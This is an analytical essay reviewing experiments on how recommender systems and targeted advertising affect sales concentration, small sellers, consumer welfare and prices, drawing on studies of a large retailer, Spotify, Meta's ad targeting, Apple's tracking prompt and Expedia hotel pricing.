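In August 2013, the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers ran a two-week experiment on 1.1 million visitors. About three-quarters saw product pages without recommendations. The rest saw one of two labelled panels, usually of six products. One showed what people who viewed the product had also viewed, and the other showed what people who bought it had also bought. The visitor's own history influenced both panels. Lee and Hosanagar analysed the data and published the final version of their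 analysis in 2019.

Both panels made purchases more concentrated, and the "also bought" panel had the stronger effect. The retailer divides its catalogue into hundreds of subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. This is how purchases were distributed among them:

| Share of purchases going to | No recommendations | "Also bought" panel |
|---|---|---|
| The largest subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
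| The five largest | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| The top quarter | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| The top half | 96.1% | 96.8% |

Only the last difference is small enough to be chance, but the others depend heavily on the largest subcategory. It gained 3.4 percentage points, more than the top quarter as a whole, so the rest of the top quarter must have lost a little. The main finding still held when Lee and Hosanagar excluded customers who had bought or viewed unusually many products.

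The effect also varied between departments. With the "also bought" panel, the Gini index for purchases rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pets and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys, but stayed at 0.74 in clothing. The increase was statistically significant in seven of the sixteen departments, and in all sixteen when Lee and Hosanagar counted individual products instead of subcategories.

Film purchases showed the pattern from the four-person example. Customers who saw the "also bought" panel bought films from more genres, but the most popular genre's share was 11 percentage points higher than in the group without recommendations. These results come from only 993 film buyers across all three groups. For the whole shop, Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change in how varied each person's purchases were. Such a change would have been very hard to detect in an experiment of this length because most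 buyers bought only one item.

The study did find that customers moved between subcategories more. Each of the five largest subcategories shared customers with 52 others on average, up from 36. But similar customers explored the same kinds of products.

Lee and Hosanagar report that the least popular subcategories sold more in absolute terms when the site showed recommendations, and lost share only because popular ones grew faster. Their other figures make this doubtful. Subcategories outside the top quarter fell from 18.5 to 16.0 per cent of purchases, while purchases per visitor rose by only 5 per cent, which implies that sales outside the top quarter fell by about 9 per cent. The two calculations may have grouped the subcategories differently, but the reported increase is too uncertain for a niche seller to rely on.

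Lee and Hosanagar defined niche products by sales rank alone, so their niche items include ordinary products that were selling badly. The experiment doesn't show how unusual designs or small sellers fared.

The experiment mainly measured the first round of the feedback loop, in which recommendations based on past sales direct people to products that already sell. The retailer updated its algorithm every three days using data from the whole site, where most visitors saw no recommendations, so purchases caused by the panels were a small part of what the algorithm learned from. The effect could have been larger if every visitor had seen the panels for a year.

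### Spotify's test against popular podcasts

Spotify's experiment had a different comparison group, whose recommendations also used personal data, though much less of it. For two weeks in spring 2019, the company showed a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had played a podcast on Spotify before. For about half of them, an algorithm used their music listening and demographic details to choose the podcasts. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

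Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation increased listening and spread it over more podcasts:

| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per 100 users | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Gini index of streams, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Gini index of follows, top 200 podcasts | 0.588 | 0.450 |

While the market became less concentrated, each listener's choices became narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with an index called Shannon entropy:

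entropy = −(sum over categories of share × ln(share))

Entropy is 0 for someone who listens only to comedy, and about 0.69 for someone who divides her time equally between comedy and crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group. The personalised group's mixes of categories also differed more from the average listener's.

Personalisation increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36 per cent, and some of that 11.5 per cent could arise because these extra listeners already had narrower interests. To allow for this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either list. These listeners' entropy fell too, by 0.07, so the narrowing seems to be real. They also played slightly fewer podcasts than they would have under the popular list, so the whole increase in listening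 came from people who would not have played any under that list.

Spotify chose both sets of recommendations before the experiment began and did not update them, so there was no feedback loop. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalised recommendations apparently did not change what people later looked for on their own.

### Why the two experiments disagree

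Recommendations concentrated sales at the retailer, but personalised recommendations spread listening out at Spotify. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the evidence as often conflicting.

Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the comparison groups. The retailer compared recommendations with none, and people who search unaided choose many different products. Spotify compared a personalised list with a list of hits. Suppose a shop's bestselling lamp gets 20 per cent of sales when customers search unaided, 30 per cent when they see personalised recommendations, and 50 per cent when they all see a bestseller list. A researcher who compared personalised recommendations with unaided search would find that they raise the lamp's share by half, while one who compared them with the bestseller list would find that they cut it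 by two-fifths.

Fleder and Hosanagar expected this, noting that a recommender could increase diversity if it replaced a bestseller list, which favours popular products even more strongly. Consistent with this, views at Alibaba became extremely concentrated when personalisation was switched off, and shoppers at Wayfair bought products that were less popular when rankings were personalised. In the Netflix simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, a popularity list would make viewing much less diverse than it is now, while choosing titles at random would make it only slightly more diverse.

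Holtz and colleagues suggest that the findings also differ because they looked at categories of podcast, while earlier studies looked at sales of individual products. This can't explain the disagreement about the market as a whole. Their own Gini figures for individual podcasts also show less concentration, and Lee and Hosanagar found more concentration whether they counted products or subcategories.

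The algorithms may matter more. Spotify's recommender predicted podcast tastes from music, so it could give two newcomers to podcasts quite different recommendations. The retailer used a standard method based on what other customers had viewed or bought. At Netflix, replacing the current system with matrix factorisation, an older personalised method, would also greatly reduce the diversity of viewing. A modern recommender might therefore concentrate a retailer's sales less than the 2013 panels did. To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of what it is compared with, one site would have to test several recommenders against both a bestseller list and an empty space.

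The Spotify comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to switch personalisation off, because the usual replacement is a list of popular products, which would probably concentrate sales further. If a site removed its recommendations without replacing them, and customers had to rely on search, sales might become less concentrated.

Even where personalisation spreads sales, the most obscure products may not benefit. At Netflix, targeting helped moderately popular titles most, whereas Anderson's long-tail argument implies that the most obscure products should gain most.

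### Products the system knows too little about

Very obscure products gain less, partly because a recommender has to show a product before it can learn who likes it. Suppose that 4 per cent of visitors click on an established lamp and 5 per cent would click on a new one, but the shop doesn't know the second figure. If it shows the new lamp to 20 people and drops it when nobody clicks, it will drop the better lamp about 36 per cent of the time.

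A niche lamp is at a greater disadvantage. Suppose it appeals to one visitor in ten, and 20 per cent of those visitors would click on it. Shown only to them, it would get five times as many clicks per view as the established lamp. Shown at random, it would get clicks from only 2 per cent of visitors, and the shop would drop it after 20 views about two-thirds of the time. The shop would need about 2,500 random views to collect 50 clicks and start to see which visitors like the lamp. The established lamp would have earned 100 clicks from the same number of views.

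A shop with millions of products can't do this for each of them. The problem is temporary for a new phone charger, which will soon attract some buyers if the shop shows it at all, but it can be permanent for an unusual product, especially one from a small seller who has no other way to attract customers.

One remedy is content-based filtering, which spread sales more widely in earlier studies cited by Lee and Hosanagar. But shops rarely used it. Only two of the several hundred clients of the firm that ran the retailer's experiment did. Lee and Hosanagar also suggest that producers create the missing data themselves. A publisher could offer readers of a popular book a discount on an obscure one on the same subject, so that the algorithm starts to connect the two books.

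The other remedy is to show people things the algorithm would not have chosen and see how they respond. A campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps did this by accident. For a week in spring 2022, the app promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave these videos a higher ranking score for a random tenth of its users, and removed each user's boost once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

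Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, so the effect on people who received one must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among these people. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the treatment group was still 3.6 per cent higher.

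Their explanation is that the app had been showing some people too little celebrity entertainment. Because it rarely showed them any, it had too little evidence that they would enjoy it to change its recommendations. The reminders produced a burst of new evidence. Afterwards, the app recommended more celebrity videos to the treatment group, along with more from related categories such as games and anime. People also watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category, which suggests that the algorithm had got better at choosing for them.

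Luo and colleagues infer this from the pattern of results, and parts of that pattern are weak. During the campaign, the average user's feed contained only about 0.4 more celebrity videos a day, on a base of 8.4, which seems small for such a large increase in viewing. They also expected the biggest response among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. They also can't rule out that a friendly message from a celebrity made people like the app more in general, although viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same.

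The experiment also didn't test niche content, since the typical celebrity in the campaign had over a million followers on the app. If a recommender with hundreds of millions of daily users can fail to detect demand for people that famous, it can presumably do the same for a small seller's products, but few small sellers will get a week of free promotion to reveal that demand. It is also unclear whether the extra viewing benefited viewers, since the app had launched the campaign because late nights were bad for them.

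More exposure for niche suppliers can leave customers worse off. Sarıtaç, Kaynar and Şahin, in *Scarcity by Design*, model a marketplace, such as one for freelancers, where customers inspect suppliers one at a time. The platform sometimes earns most by sending part of its traffic to the suppliers who fit customers worst. When steering customers towards niche suppliers raises the platform's revenue in this way, suppliers generally gain and customers lose. The result is theoretical, and requires patient customers and plenty of suppliers. But the Gini index could fall by the same amount whether people were finding unusual things they loved or wasting time on things that didn't suit them.

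### AI shopping assistants

An AI shopping assistant takes a request in ordinary language and replies with a few products, or picks one itself. Judging by the mechanisms above, it could either spread sales to niche products or concentrate them. If a shopper asks for a brass lamp with a switch on the cord, the assistant can suggest one that fits her description even if nobody has bought it yet. This would reduce the cold-start problem for niche products if their sellers describe them well.

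On the other hand, an assistant that suggests three products leaves much less room for obscure ones than a page of 48. If it relies on ratings, numbers of reviews or well-known brands to choose them, it would put new and small sellers at a disadvantage, however well their products matched the request. If thousands of people ask for "a good desk lamp" and get the same three answers, the assistant would tend to concentrate sales on those three lamps.

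These are predictions, and sales data could prove them wrong. A useful experiment would compare the assistant's suggestions with the search results the same shoppers would otherwise have used. It would need to count sales by size of seller as well as by product, because an assistant that is good at finding unusual lamps might find most of them in large companies' catalogues.

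## Targeted advertising and small businesses

When recommender systems have not learned to show a seller's product, the seller can pay for targeted advertising, in which a platform uses personal data to choose who sees an ad. Many shops sell sponsored places in their own rankings, but most research on targeted advertising by small businesses concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

The data used to target these ads often come from other companies' sites and apps. A shoe shop can install a Meta "pixel", a few lines of code that send Meta data when a visitor buys something. If the shop chooses sales as the ad's goal, Meta shows the ad to some people, uses the pixel data to see who buys, and trains a model to predict who else would. It then shows the ad more to those people while the campaign is running. Meta sells each ad slot by auction, so the shop has to outbid other advertisers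 who want to reach the same person.

Ads and recommendations are becoming harder to separate. eMarketer's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta now also uses data from other businesses to personalise people's feeds and its AI's responses.

### Why a small business might depend on it

Suppose it costs $15 to show an ad to 1,000 people, and 1 in 100 potential customers who see the ad will buy. Half of all viewers are potential customers for a toothpaste, but only 1 in 200 is a potential customer for a left-handed guitar. Without targeting, 1,000 views bring the toothpaste company five buyers, at a cost of $3 each. The guitar maker gets one buyer for every 20,000 views, at a cost of $300. If Meta could identify potential customers perfectly, both companies would pay $1.50 per buyer, a saving of 50 per cent for the toothpaste company and 99.5 per cent for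 the guitar maker.

This argument applies to any seller of niche products, including a large company that makes left-handed guitars. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, likewise describes off-site data as especially valuable to sellers of niche products competing with mass-produced ones.

Small businesses have other reasons to depend on targeting. They are less likely to be well known or to have many existing customers, and they rely heavily on online advertising, whereas larger companies make more use of traditional channels such as television. However, Meta's model needs purchases to learn from, and small businesses have few. Meta advises sellers to target by purchases only if they expect at least 50 a week from a campaign, and many campaigns get fewer.

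### Changing the data that Meta's ads aim at

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what sellers would lose without purchase data. For one week in autumn 2021, they ran an experiment in each of tens of thousands of live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Meta told advertisers about the study, and 6 per cent of those who saw the notice opted out.

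In each campaign, Meta continued to aim the ad at likely buyers for 5 per cent of the audience. For another 5 per cent, it aimed the ad at people likely to click, whom it can identify using data from its own apps. In each group, it withheld the ad from a random tenth of users and showed them the runner-up in the ad auction instead. Comparing purchases by people who were and weren't assigned the ad shows how many customers bought because of it.

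The main results cover 70,909 campaigns that seemed likely to reach Meta's recommended minimum. The median campaign gained 26.2 customers per $1,000 when Meta aimed at buyers, and the median loss from aiming at clickers instead was 6.2 customers per $1,000. These figures imply that the cost of an additional customer rises 31 per cent, from $38.16 to $49.93. A business with the median weekly budget of $1,259 would gain about 25 customers a week instead of 33.

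For a business with thin margins, the difference between 33 customers and 25 could decide whether advertising is worthwhile. If each customer brings in $50 before advertising costs, a business that spends $1,259 on advertising makes $391 with 33 customers and loses $9 with 25.

About 10 per cent of campaigns would have done better by aiming at clicks. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that Meta's model sometimes targets people who were going to buy anyway, much as Netflix often recommends titles that people would have watched regardless.

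In the experiment, Meta could still use people's past purchases elsewhere to predict who would click, so losing all off-site data might hurt sellers more. On the other hand, the researchers had to use a simplified version of click targeting, which cost about 10 per cent more per purchase than Meta's real version, but they found that this made little difference to their main result.

The results for small and large advertisers are easy to misread because Wernerfelt and colleagues define size by spending on Meta. They call an advertiser small if it spent less than the median, about $13,500, in the previous eight weeks.

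| Median figures | Small advertisers | Large advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Additional customers per $1,000, aiming at buyers | 80.9 | 13.5 |
| Customers lost per $1,000, aiming at clicks | 17.6 | 3.8 |
| Cost per additional customer, aiming at buyers | $12.37 | $74.06 |
| Cost per additional customer, aiming at clicks | $15.82 | $103 |
| Increase in cost | 28% | 39% |

Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that losing the data hurts small advertisers disproportionately because they lose more customers per $1,000. But small advertisers had far more customers per $1,000 to begin with, and large advertisers' costs rise more in percentage terms. The researchers prefer the absolute comparison because a percentage built from two separate medians can change when either median does. That concern is reasonable, but the absolute figures don't establish which group is hurt more either, because the study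 doesn't measure what each customer is worth. A large advertiser that pays $74 for a customer presumably expects to earn more from that customer than a small one that pays $12.

When averages are used instead of medians, small advertisers lose 17 per cent of their additional customers and large ones lose 16 per cent. These figures are also unreliable, because the average losses in the two halves of the sample are 30.5 and 5.0 customers per $1,000, which should give an overall average of about 18, but the paper's estimate for the whole sample is 7.5. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that purchase data help most advertisers, but little evidence that they help small ones proportionally more.

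*Benefits of Tailored Advertising*, from the advertising industry body NAI, presents the result differently. It gives the cost increase from $38.16 to $49.93 as the figure for a small business and says that larger businesses would see a smaller increase. But those costs are for the whole sample, and the original paper's percentages show a larger increase for larger businesses.

Wernerfelt and Robert Moakler worked for Meta during the research, and Moakler owns Meta stock. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but could not block publication on the basis of its findings. The other two researchers, Anna Tuchman and Bradley Shapiro, report no financial relationship with Meta. The study's main estimate of the increase in costs fell from 37 per cent in a 2022 draft to 31 per cent in the version *Marketing Science* published in 2025.

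### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Roughly 80 to 85 per cent of those asked said no. Meta then had less data for deciding who should see an ad, and often couldn't tell whether someone who saw it went on to buy. The change mainly affected how sellers find new customers elsewhere, unlike browser restrictions that make it harder for a shop to recognise its own visitors.

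Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, used the change to study how sellers fared when many users withdrew their data at once. They first compared campaigns that the same advertisers ran on Meta. After the prompt, the share of people who clicked fell by 37 per cent in campaigns aimed at purchases, relative to campaigns aimed at clicks. They used clicks because Meta's count of purchases had become unreliable.

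Sellers that depended most on Meta responded by moving about 5 percentage points of their advertising spending to Google. Even so, Aridor and colleagues found that over the next 18 months, revenue at online retailers that had received an above-median share of their sales through Meta fell by between a third and two-fifths relative to retailers that had received less.

Small firms accounted for this result. The 2024 estimates imply a relative fall of 68 per cent among small firms that depended on Meta, and no clear change among large ones. In separate data from 222 firms that used Shopify, orders from new customers fell by 29 per cent at the more dependent firms. Repeat orders fell by less, and that fall could have been due to chance. This pattern would be expected if the problem was advertising, since existing customers already know about the shop.

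The size of the effect is harder to believe. Visits from Meta brought in only 4 per cent of the average firm's revenue before the change, and less than 18 per cent at nearly all firms. These figures understate Meta's importance, because someone who sees an ad on Instagram and later reaches the shop through Google counts as a Google customer. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*, which summarises the final paper, gives much higher figures for Meta's share of traffic, about 60 per cent for small firms and 30 per cent for large ones. Even so, a fall of 68 per cent would mean that Meta had generated most of these firms' sales.

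Part of the explanation may be that the 2024 estimates average the logarithm of each firm's revenue, which gives a lot of weight to firms that collapse. If nine firms in ten kept the same revenue and the tenth lost 99 per cent, the result would be a 37 per cent fall. If all ten had started with equal revenue, their total revenue would have fallen by only about 10 per cent.

The pandemic is another possible explanation. The year before the prompt was unusually good for online shopping, and young online brands that advertised on Instagram may have lost more than others when physical shops reopened. Aridor and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' revenues were diverging before the prompt, and the estimate shrank only somewhat when they allowed each product category its own trend. These findings make the pandemic a less likely explanation, but the year they checked was almost entirely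 a pandemic year.

The version since published in *Management Science*, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, uses several methods and reports a fall of 8 to 40 per cent relative to less exposed firms. The range is a better guide than any single figure. The paper still finds that smaller firms bore most of the loss, though some of these firms are fairly substantial. The median retailer in the 2024 data sold about $359,000 of goods a month, so a firm below the median could have annual sales of $4 million.

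The study received funding from the Marketing Science Institute, the Law & Economics Center's programme on privacy and a centre at UCLA. Its data came from an anonymous supplier and from Grips Intelligence, where one of the researchers, Maximilian Kaiser, is director of data science, according to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025). The university also reports that the French competition authority, which fined Apple €150 million over the prompt, used the findings to reject Apple's argument that advertisers had not suffered.

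### Whether buyers benefit

These studies measure sellers' customers and revenue. To measure the effect on buyers, researchers need to know what buyers would have bought without the ad. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, ran two online experiments in which each participant compared products from targeted ads they had been shown, competing products found through search, and random products.

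The advertised products tended to come from lower-quality sellers than products found by search, and to cost more when the two were identical. Participants had also heard of fewer of the advertisers, according to Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023). Digital Content Next represents publishers, many of which compete with Meta for advertising, so it also has an interest in the result.

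Small businesses advertise to reach people who haven't heard of them, so participants' unfamiliarity with the sellers doesn't count against the ads. The results on price and quality are more worrying, because they suggest that some buyers would have done better to search for the same product instead of buying through the ad. A seller who pays $38 to find a customer has to recover that money somehow, unlike one who appears in search results for free.

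But search is a fair comparison only if the buyer would have searched. Someone who had never thought of owning a left-handed guitar would not have looked for one. The price comparison also requires an identical product from another seller, so it can't cover goods that only one small business makes. Targeted ads seem most likely to help buyers in these cases, but they might also create wants that buyers would have been fine without.

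Wernerfelt and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. Six months after their experiment, they looked again at who was buying from the advertisers. The cost per additional customer was then $112.69 for ads aimed at buyers and would have been $154.77 for ads aimed at clicks. If people were still buying six months later, they were probably not too disappointed. But Meta may have kept showing them ads in the meantime, and the difference between the two kinds of ad is uncertain. Wernerfelt and colleagues put it at 16 per cent in slides from 2023 and at 37 per cent in the later paper.

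Consumers could also lose if restrictions on tracking deprived free apps of advertising revenue. Advertising companies predicted serious harm when Apple introduced its prompt, as Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) note in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* In an earlier version, Cheyre and co-authors (2024) found that the number of apps fell at first but recovered quickly. Alessandro Acquisti worked on both this study and the comparison of ads with search results. He has also testified that regulators' standard tools underestimate the harms of behavioural advertising, as LaMontagne reports in *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising*. The sceptical evidence therefore comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers, as does much of the evidence for the value of Meta's data.

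### New sales and sales taken from rivals

A seller may gain a customer by taking one from another seller. In Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment, people who didn't get a seller's ad got the runner-up's instead. If the guitar maker's ad wins a sale that the runner-up would otherwise have made, the experiment counts the guitar maker's additional customer but not the runner-up's lost sale.

Aridor and colleagues compare exposed with less exposed firms, which has a similar problem. Suppose two shops each have 100 customers, and the prompt causes 10 customers to move from the shop that depends on Meta to the other. The first shop now has 90 customers, 18 per cent fewer than the second shop's 110, even though total sales haven't changed.

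*Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, 2025) looked at whole industries to try to determine whether ads mainly take customers from rivals or bring in new ones. In the first case, making ads less effective should save every firm money, so profits would rise, more firms would enter and prices would fall. In the second, it should shrink the market, leaving fewer firms and higher prices.

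One study used data on 1.4 million American advertisers to work out how much of each industry's spending on Meta ads had gone on ads shown to people who later refused tracking. The share ranged from about 30 per cent for esports to 65 per cent for clothing shops. The study compared the most exposed tenth of industries with the least exposed tenth, before and after Apple's tracking change. In the most exposed industries, spending on Meta ads fell by about 28 per cent, the number of business establishments fell by 1 per cent, and prices rose by 2.9 per cent. The effects were larger for small advertisers, although "small" here meant almost anyone spending less than $500,000 a year.

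Deisenroth and colleagues conclude that digital advertising mainly expands markets. Their finding that ad spending fell is convincing because the fall was large and closely connected to the prompt. Their results for firms and prices are less convincing. The most exposed industries included clothing, sports goods and coffee shops, while the least exposed included telephone services and religious organisations. Prices and numbers of businesses in the two groups could easily have diverged in 2021 and 2022 because of reopening, shortages and high inflation. Meta supplied the advertising data, and Wernerfelt was one of the researchers.

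Even if the conclusion is right for industries as a whole, it doesn't show what share of a small seller's gain is new business rather than sales taken from other sellers. The share is probably higher for an unusual product than for a phone charger, because someone who doesn't see the ad for the charger will buy a similar one elsewhere. Meta could measure this more directly by withholding all ads for, say, lamps from a random group of users and using its pixels to count the lamps they buy from any seller.

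### The platform's share

Advertisers pay Meta for every additional customer, so the platform takes part of the gain from targeting. If a customer is worth $50 to the median advertiser, Meta gets $38 and the seller keeps $12. Competition can push Meta's share higher. When two guitar makers want to reach the same left-handed guitarist, each has a reason to keep raising its bid until little profit is left.

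A large advertiser can raise the price of advertising for everyone. Meta's average price for a thousand views fell by 6 per cent from $15 in early 2025, around the time that Temu, the Chinese-owned shopping site, cut its American advertising. Digiday cautions that it is hard to separate the effect of Temu's cuts from that of the wider instability in the market.

Ad prices also affect who bears the loss when targeting gets worse. Wernerfelt and colleagues changed the targeting for only a small part of each campaign, so ad prices stayed about the same and sellers bore the loss. When Apple's prompt affected everyone, advertisers had reason to bid less. Cecere and Lemaire (2022) found that, after the change, ads shown to iPhone users led to 8 per cent fewer actions per view and the price per view fell by 10 per cent. The cost per action therefore fell by about 2 per cent, which suggests that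 Meta absorbed the loss on these users. A newer version of the paper (Cecere and Lemaire, 2024) again found a 10 per cent fall in price, measured relative to ads for Android users.

The fall in prices probably makes the outcome look too good for sellers. Some advertisers may have switched to Android users and pushed up the prices used for comparison. The actions also included clicks, and the effect was stronger for actions that are harder to obtain, such as installing an app. A small shop that needs purchases could still have paid more for each one. But the fall in prices shows that Meta keeps some of the value of better targeting, because advertisers pay more for ads when targeting works.

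Meta's share of the gains from targeted advertising depends partly on whether sellers have good alternatives. In *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, Aridor, Hollenbeck and McCarthy argue that other advertising networks are poor substitutes for Meta, since sellers lost revenue despite moving some of their spending elsewhere. In *Digital Media Mergers*, Katz and Allcott (2025) simulated splitting Facebook and Instagram into competitors for advertisers. Advertisers gained, but the platforms lost, as did users, who saw more ads. The combined benefit to all three groups changed little.

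## How sellers change their prices in response

Meta keeps part of the gain from better targeting by charging advertisers more, and sellers can similarly charge buyers more. If a recommender sends a shop people who particularly like its products, the shop can raise its prices and lose few of those customers. The experiments at Alibaba and Wayfair couldn't measure this effect because both groups faced the same prices. Economists have mostly studied it with models instead, and their results differ widely.

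### A worked example

Suppose a product costs nothing to make and is worth 10 to a buyer it suits and 6 to a buyer it doesn't. There are many such products, but each buyer sees only one and either buys it or leaves.

If the platform picks products at random, half of a seller's visitors are well matched. She can charge 6 and sell to everyone, earning 6 per visitor, or charge 10 and sell to half of them, earning 5 per visitor, so she charges 6. Well-matched buyers gain 4 and the others gain nothing, so average consumer surplus is 2.

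Now suppose a recommender matches everyone perfectly. If the price stayed at 6, consumer surplus would rise to 4. But every visitor is now willing to pay 10, so the seller charges 10 and consumer surplus falls to 0. Total welfare still rises from 8 to 10, and the seller gets all 10.

Real recommenders are somewhere in between. The seller gains from charging 10 once more than 60 per cent of her visitors are well matched:

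| Well-matched visitors | Price | Average buyer gets | Seller gets per visitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 80% | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100%, but the recommender shows only products priced at 7 or less | 7 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

As matching improves, buyers gain a little at first and then lose all their surplus. At a 70 per cent match rate, total welfare is lower than with random display, because three in ten visitors would have paid 6 but now leave without buying. If buyers were more varied, the price would rise gradually instead of jumping, but the same two forces would apply.

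In the last row, a seller who charges more than 7 gets no visitors, so she charges 7. Buyers get 3, which is more than they got from random display, and nobody loses a worthwhile purchase. The same matching technology can therefore leave buyers better or worse off, depending on how the recommender treats prices.

Sellers in the example have a lot of power because each buyer sees only one product. If the page showed her two equally suitable products, each seller would have a reason to undercut the other, and the price could fall almost to zero. So prices depend heavily on how many good alternatives a buyer has and how easily she can find them.

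### One price for everybody

The seller in this example charges everyone the same price. She raises it because the mix of people who see her product has changed, and she doesn't need to know anything about any of them.

Charging each person a different price is a separate practice, usually called personalised pricing or price discrimination. With random display, a seller who could tell buyers apart would charge 10 to those the product suits and 6 to the rest. Buyers would gain nothing, as under perfect matching, but the total would stay at 8 because nobody would be better matched.

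Kaye draws the same distinction and points out that personalised recommendations change the market price that all consumers face. A ban on personalised pricing would therefore not prevent the price increase. Two friends who compared prices would not notice it, since both would see the same price. Someone who ignored the recommendations would still pay more, as long as most other people followed them.

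### Hotel prices on Expedia

Kaye's study of Expedia is the most detailed attempt to measure the price response with data from a real platform. Expedia released the data for a public competition in 2013. The data cover 332,344 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013, and record the hotels shown in each search, up to 38, and which ones people clicked and booked. Kaye's main results are for the destination with the most revenue, which has more than 700 hotels.

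Kaye's model has three parts. Travellers look down a list of hotels and choose which to click on to see the final price and exact location. Expedia orders the list, and Kaye trained an algorithm to imitate its default order. The algorithm put about 72 per cent of pairs of hotels in the same order as Expedia did. Hotels choose the prices that earn them the most. In the model, the main cost of selling a room is losing the chance to sell it to someone else later.

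The most profitable price satisfies

(price − cost) / price = 1 / (percentage of bookings lost when the price rises by 1 per cent)

where the cost includes an allowance for commission and tax. Kaye's slides from January 2025 put numbers on his imaginary Elvis Hotel. It charges $120 a night when most of the people who see it are ordinary travellers, and $160 when they are mostly Elvis fans. If a room costs $80, these prices fit a hotel that loses 3 per cent of its bookings for each 1 per cent increase when ordinary travellers see it, and only 2 per cent when fans do.

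The slides give two other ways a recommender can affect prices. It can change how far a hotel drops down the list when the hotel raises its price. It can also place close substitutes, such as two Elvis-themed hotels, side by side or far apart. These effects could raise or lower prices.

Kaye then replaced Expedia's default order with four recommenders, each using more data than the one before. He trained them on searches in which Expedia had shown hotels in random order, so that a hotel's usual place in the list would not distort what they learned. The changes in consumer surplus below are percentages of booking revenue.

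| Data the recommender uses | Consumer surplus, prices fixed | Consumer surplus after hotels reprice | Hotel profits after hotels reprice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels only, including their prices elsewhere | +4.8% | −1.5% | +4.7% |
| Also the search, such as length of stay | +5.4% | −3.4% | +4.8% |
| Also the traveller's country and time of search | +4.5% | −3.6% | +4.9% |
| Also past purchases | +2.3% | −5.0% | +4.9% |

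The bottom row gives the paper's main result. With fixed prices, full personalisation gives consumers a gain worth 2.3 per cent of booking revenue. Once hotels adjust their prices, consumers instead have a loss worth 5 per cent of booking revenue, and hotel profits rise by 4.9 per cent. People book 4.5 per cent fewer nights, and consumers lose nearly twice as much as hotels gain, so total welfare falls. Scaled up to all of Expedia's bookings in 2013, consumers' gain with fixed prices would have been about $0.9 billion and their loss after the price changes about $2 billion, although this assumes that the effects in one destination would have held for every booking.

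If this result applied generally, it would undermine estimates that hold prices fixed, such as the simulated gain of $8.9 per purchase at Wayfair. But most of the price response seems to come from replacing Expedia's old ranking with a different one, and very little from personal data. The recommender in the top row of the table uses no data about the traveller, yet it accounts for 96 per cent of the increase in hotel profits. The average price paid per night rises by about 4.3 per cent with that recommender and by 4.7 per cent with full personalisation.

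Kaye's explanation is that better-matched travellers are less sensitive to price. This could also explain the result for the recommender in the top row, if it is better at finding good hotels. Alternatively, Expedia's old ranking may have penalised high prices more than the new ones do. The results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Consumers lose more as the recommender uses more data, with the change in their surplus going from −1.5 to −5.0 per cent. Only about 1 percentage point of that 3.5-point decline comes from the price response, because consumer surplus falls by 2.5 points between the top row and the bottom one even with prices fixed. It is odd that more data about people should make their matches worse. Kaye suspects a limitation of his model of travellers, which leaves out some of the personal data that the recommenders use and so may not count a better match as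 better.

The personal data also did little to improve the recommenders' rankings. The algorithm put 30.2 per cent of pairs of hotels in the wrong order without any information about the search or the traveller, and 30.0 per cent with all of it. Because the improvement was so small, the study provides little evidence about whether better matches are worth higher prices.

### What the Expedia result depends on

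The loss to consumers under full personalisation varies little across the three assumptions Kaye tested about hotels' costs. It is 4.7 per cent of revenue if the cost of another room is constant. If costs fall at first and then rise as a hotel fills up, it is 5.0 or 5.7 per cent, depending on whether the pattern differs between hotels with different star ratings.

The estimates of search costs are more worrying because they are implausibly high. They imply that clicking on the first hotel in the list costs the median traveller $99 in time and effort, and clicking on the twenty-fifth costs $181. People probably click on few hotels because they don't notice the others or don't think it's worth looking, and the model counts this as effort. If the model greatly overstates the cost of comparing hotels, it may well also overstate how much a hotel can charge the people who see it.

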